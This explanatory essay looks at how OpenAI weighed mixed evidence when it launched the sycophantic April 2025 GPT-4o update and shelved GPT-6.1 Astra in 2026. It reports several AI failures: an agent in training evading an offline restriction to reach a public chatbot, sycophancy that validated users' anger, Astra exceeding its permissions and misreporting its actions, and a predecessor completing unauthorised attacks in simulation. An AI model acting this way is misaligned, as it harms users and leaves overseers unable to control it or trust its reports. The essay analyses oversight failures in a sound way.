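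A working off switch helps only if people use it in time. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* describes an incident on 20 September 2026 in which an AI agent in training got around a restriction meant to keep it offline and reached a public chatbot. OpenAI's monitoring system raised an alert after 15 minutes, but the company took about two and a half more hours to stop the training run.

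### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI faced conflicting evidence when it updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, in April 2025. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the company came to release it.

The update combined several changes, including a new training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy, and that user ratings had probably worsened the problem because they sometimes favour agreeable answers.

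Before the launch, the results of OpenAI's standard tests generally looked good, including those for the model's behaviour. In an A/B test, which gives different versions to different users, the small number of people who tried the new version seemed to like it. But some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. They were mostly concerned about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI's written guidelines for its models discouraged sycophancy, but its launch process had no specific test for it.

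OpenAI weighed the testers' doubts against the positive results and launched the update because users liked it. It later called this the wrong decision.

An A/B test is a good way to find out whether a new version causes a change, but the measures used here were not fully independent of the optimisation. The test tracked thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, users' preferences and how much they used the product, and OpenAI had just trained the model on the same kind of ratings. A model that had learned to please users could therefore be expected to do well on the test, whether or not it served them better.

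This can change the decision, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose there was a 20% chance beforehand that the update would do harm, and testers are twice as likely to have vague doubts about a harmful update as about a harmless one. Their doubts raise the probability of harm to 33%. If the A/B test were an independent alarm with the error rates used earlier, the lack of an alarm would lower the probability to 18%, and with a threshold of 25%, OpenAI should launch. But if the A/B test can't detect this kind of harm, the lack of an alarm is no evidence of safety, so the probability stays at 33% and OpenAI should wait.

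The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. OpenAI monitored early use and feedback over the weekend, and by Sunday it was clear the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night the company changed the instructions the model receives with every conversation, which reduced much of the harm. On Monday it began a full rollback to the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

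The rollback was fairly quick and didn't depend on knowing which change was responsible. But it could not undo advice that people had already followed, and ChatGPT had 500 million users a week, according to OpenAI's earlier account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. That account also says OpenAI had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction.

OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before launches and to treat problems with a model's behaviour as possible reasons to block a launch. It also promised to block launches based on qualitative evidence, even when A/B tests look good. OpenAI published these accounts itself, within days of the rollback, so its explanation of the cause is provisional. To confirm it, OpenAI would have to train versions of the model with different combinations of the changes and compare them.

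### The decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra

In September 2026, OpenAI made the opposite choice and shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, a model meant to handle more complex tasks with less human help. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). It sometimes exceeded its permissions and didn't always report its actions accurately.

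The evidence was mixed again. Mint reports that the model was less prone to "laziness", or giving up when a task became difficult. A more persistent model gets more work done, but it may also keep going when it should ask for permission. An overseer who tracked only completed tasks might see an improvement. Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* reports that the model did worse than its predecessor on two safety evaluations but doesn't identify them.

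OpenAI trusted good test results over a vague impression when it assessed GPT-4o. With GPT-6.1 Astra, it gave poor safety results more weight than gains in persistence. That decision is consistent with its promise to treat bad behaviour as a reason to block a launch, but it is a weaker test of its promise to act on qualitative evidence, because formal evaluations had identified the faults and nobody had to stop the launch on an impression alone.

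The faults also threatened the evidence OpenAI would need after a launch. Sycophancy makes user ratings less reliable. When a model misreports its own actions, the overseer has to check independent records of what it did. If the overseer keeps relying on the model's reports, harm may rise while the number of alarms falls.

Comparing a new model with its predecessor can also hide a gradual decline. The UK's AI Security Institute tested GPT-6 Astra, the predecessor of GPT-6.1 Astra, in simulated cybersecurity tasks without OpenAI's standard safeguards. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* reports that GPT-6 Astra completed an unauthorised attack in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. The institute noted that the result could have been affected if the model was aware it was in a simulation. Even so, a new model that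 only matched GPT-6 Astra on this test would do much worse than GPT-5.6 Sol. Developers should therefore also compare each new model with a fixed standard or a much older version.

It's harder to learn from a decision to stop than from a decision to launch. Public use of the GPT-4o update showed within days that OpenAI had missed a problem. But while GPT-6.1 Astra remains unreleased, public use can't show whether it would have been safe enough. Over time, overseers will find out about more of the problems they missed than of their false alarms, and may become too ready to stop. Continuing to test unreleased models under tight restrictions would help correct this.
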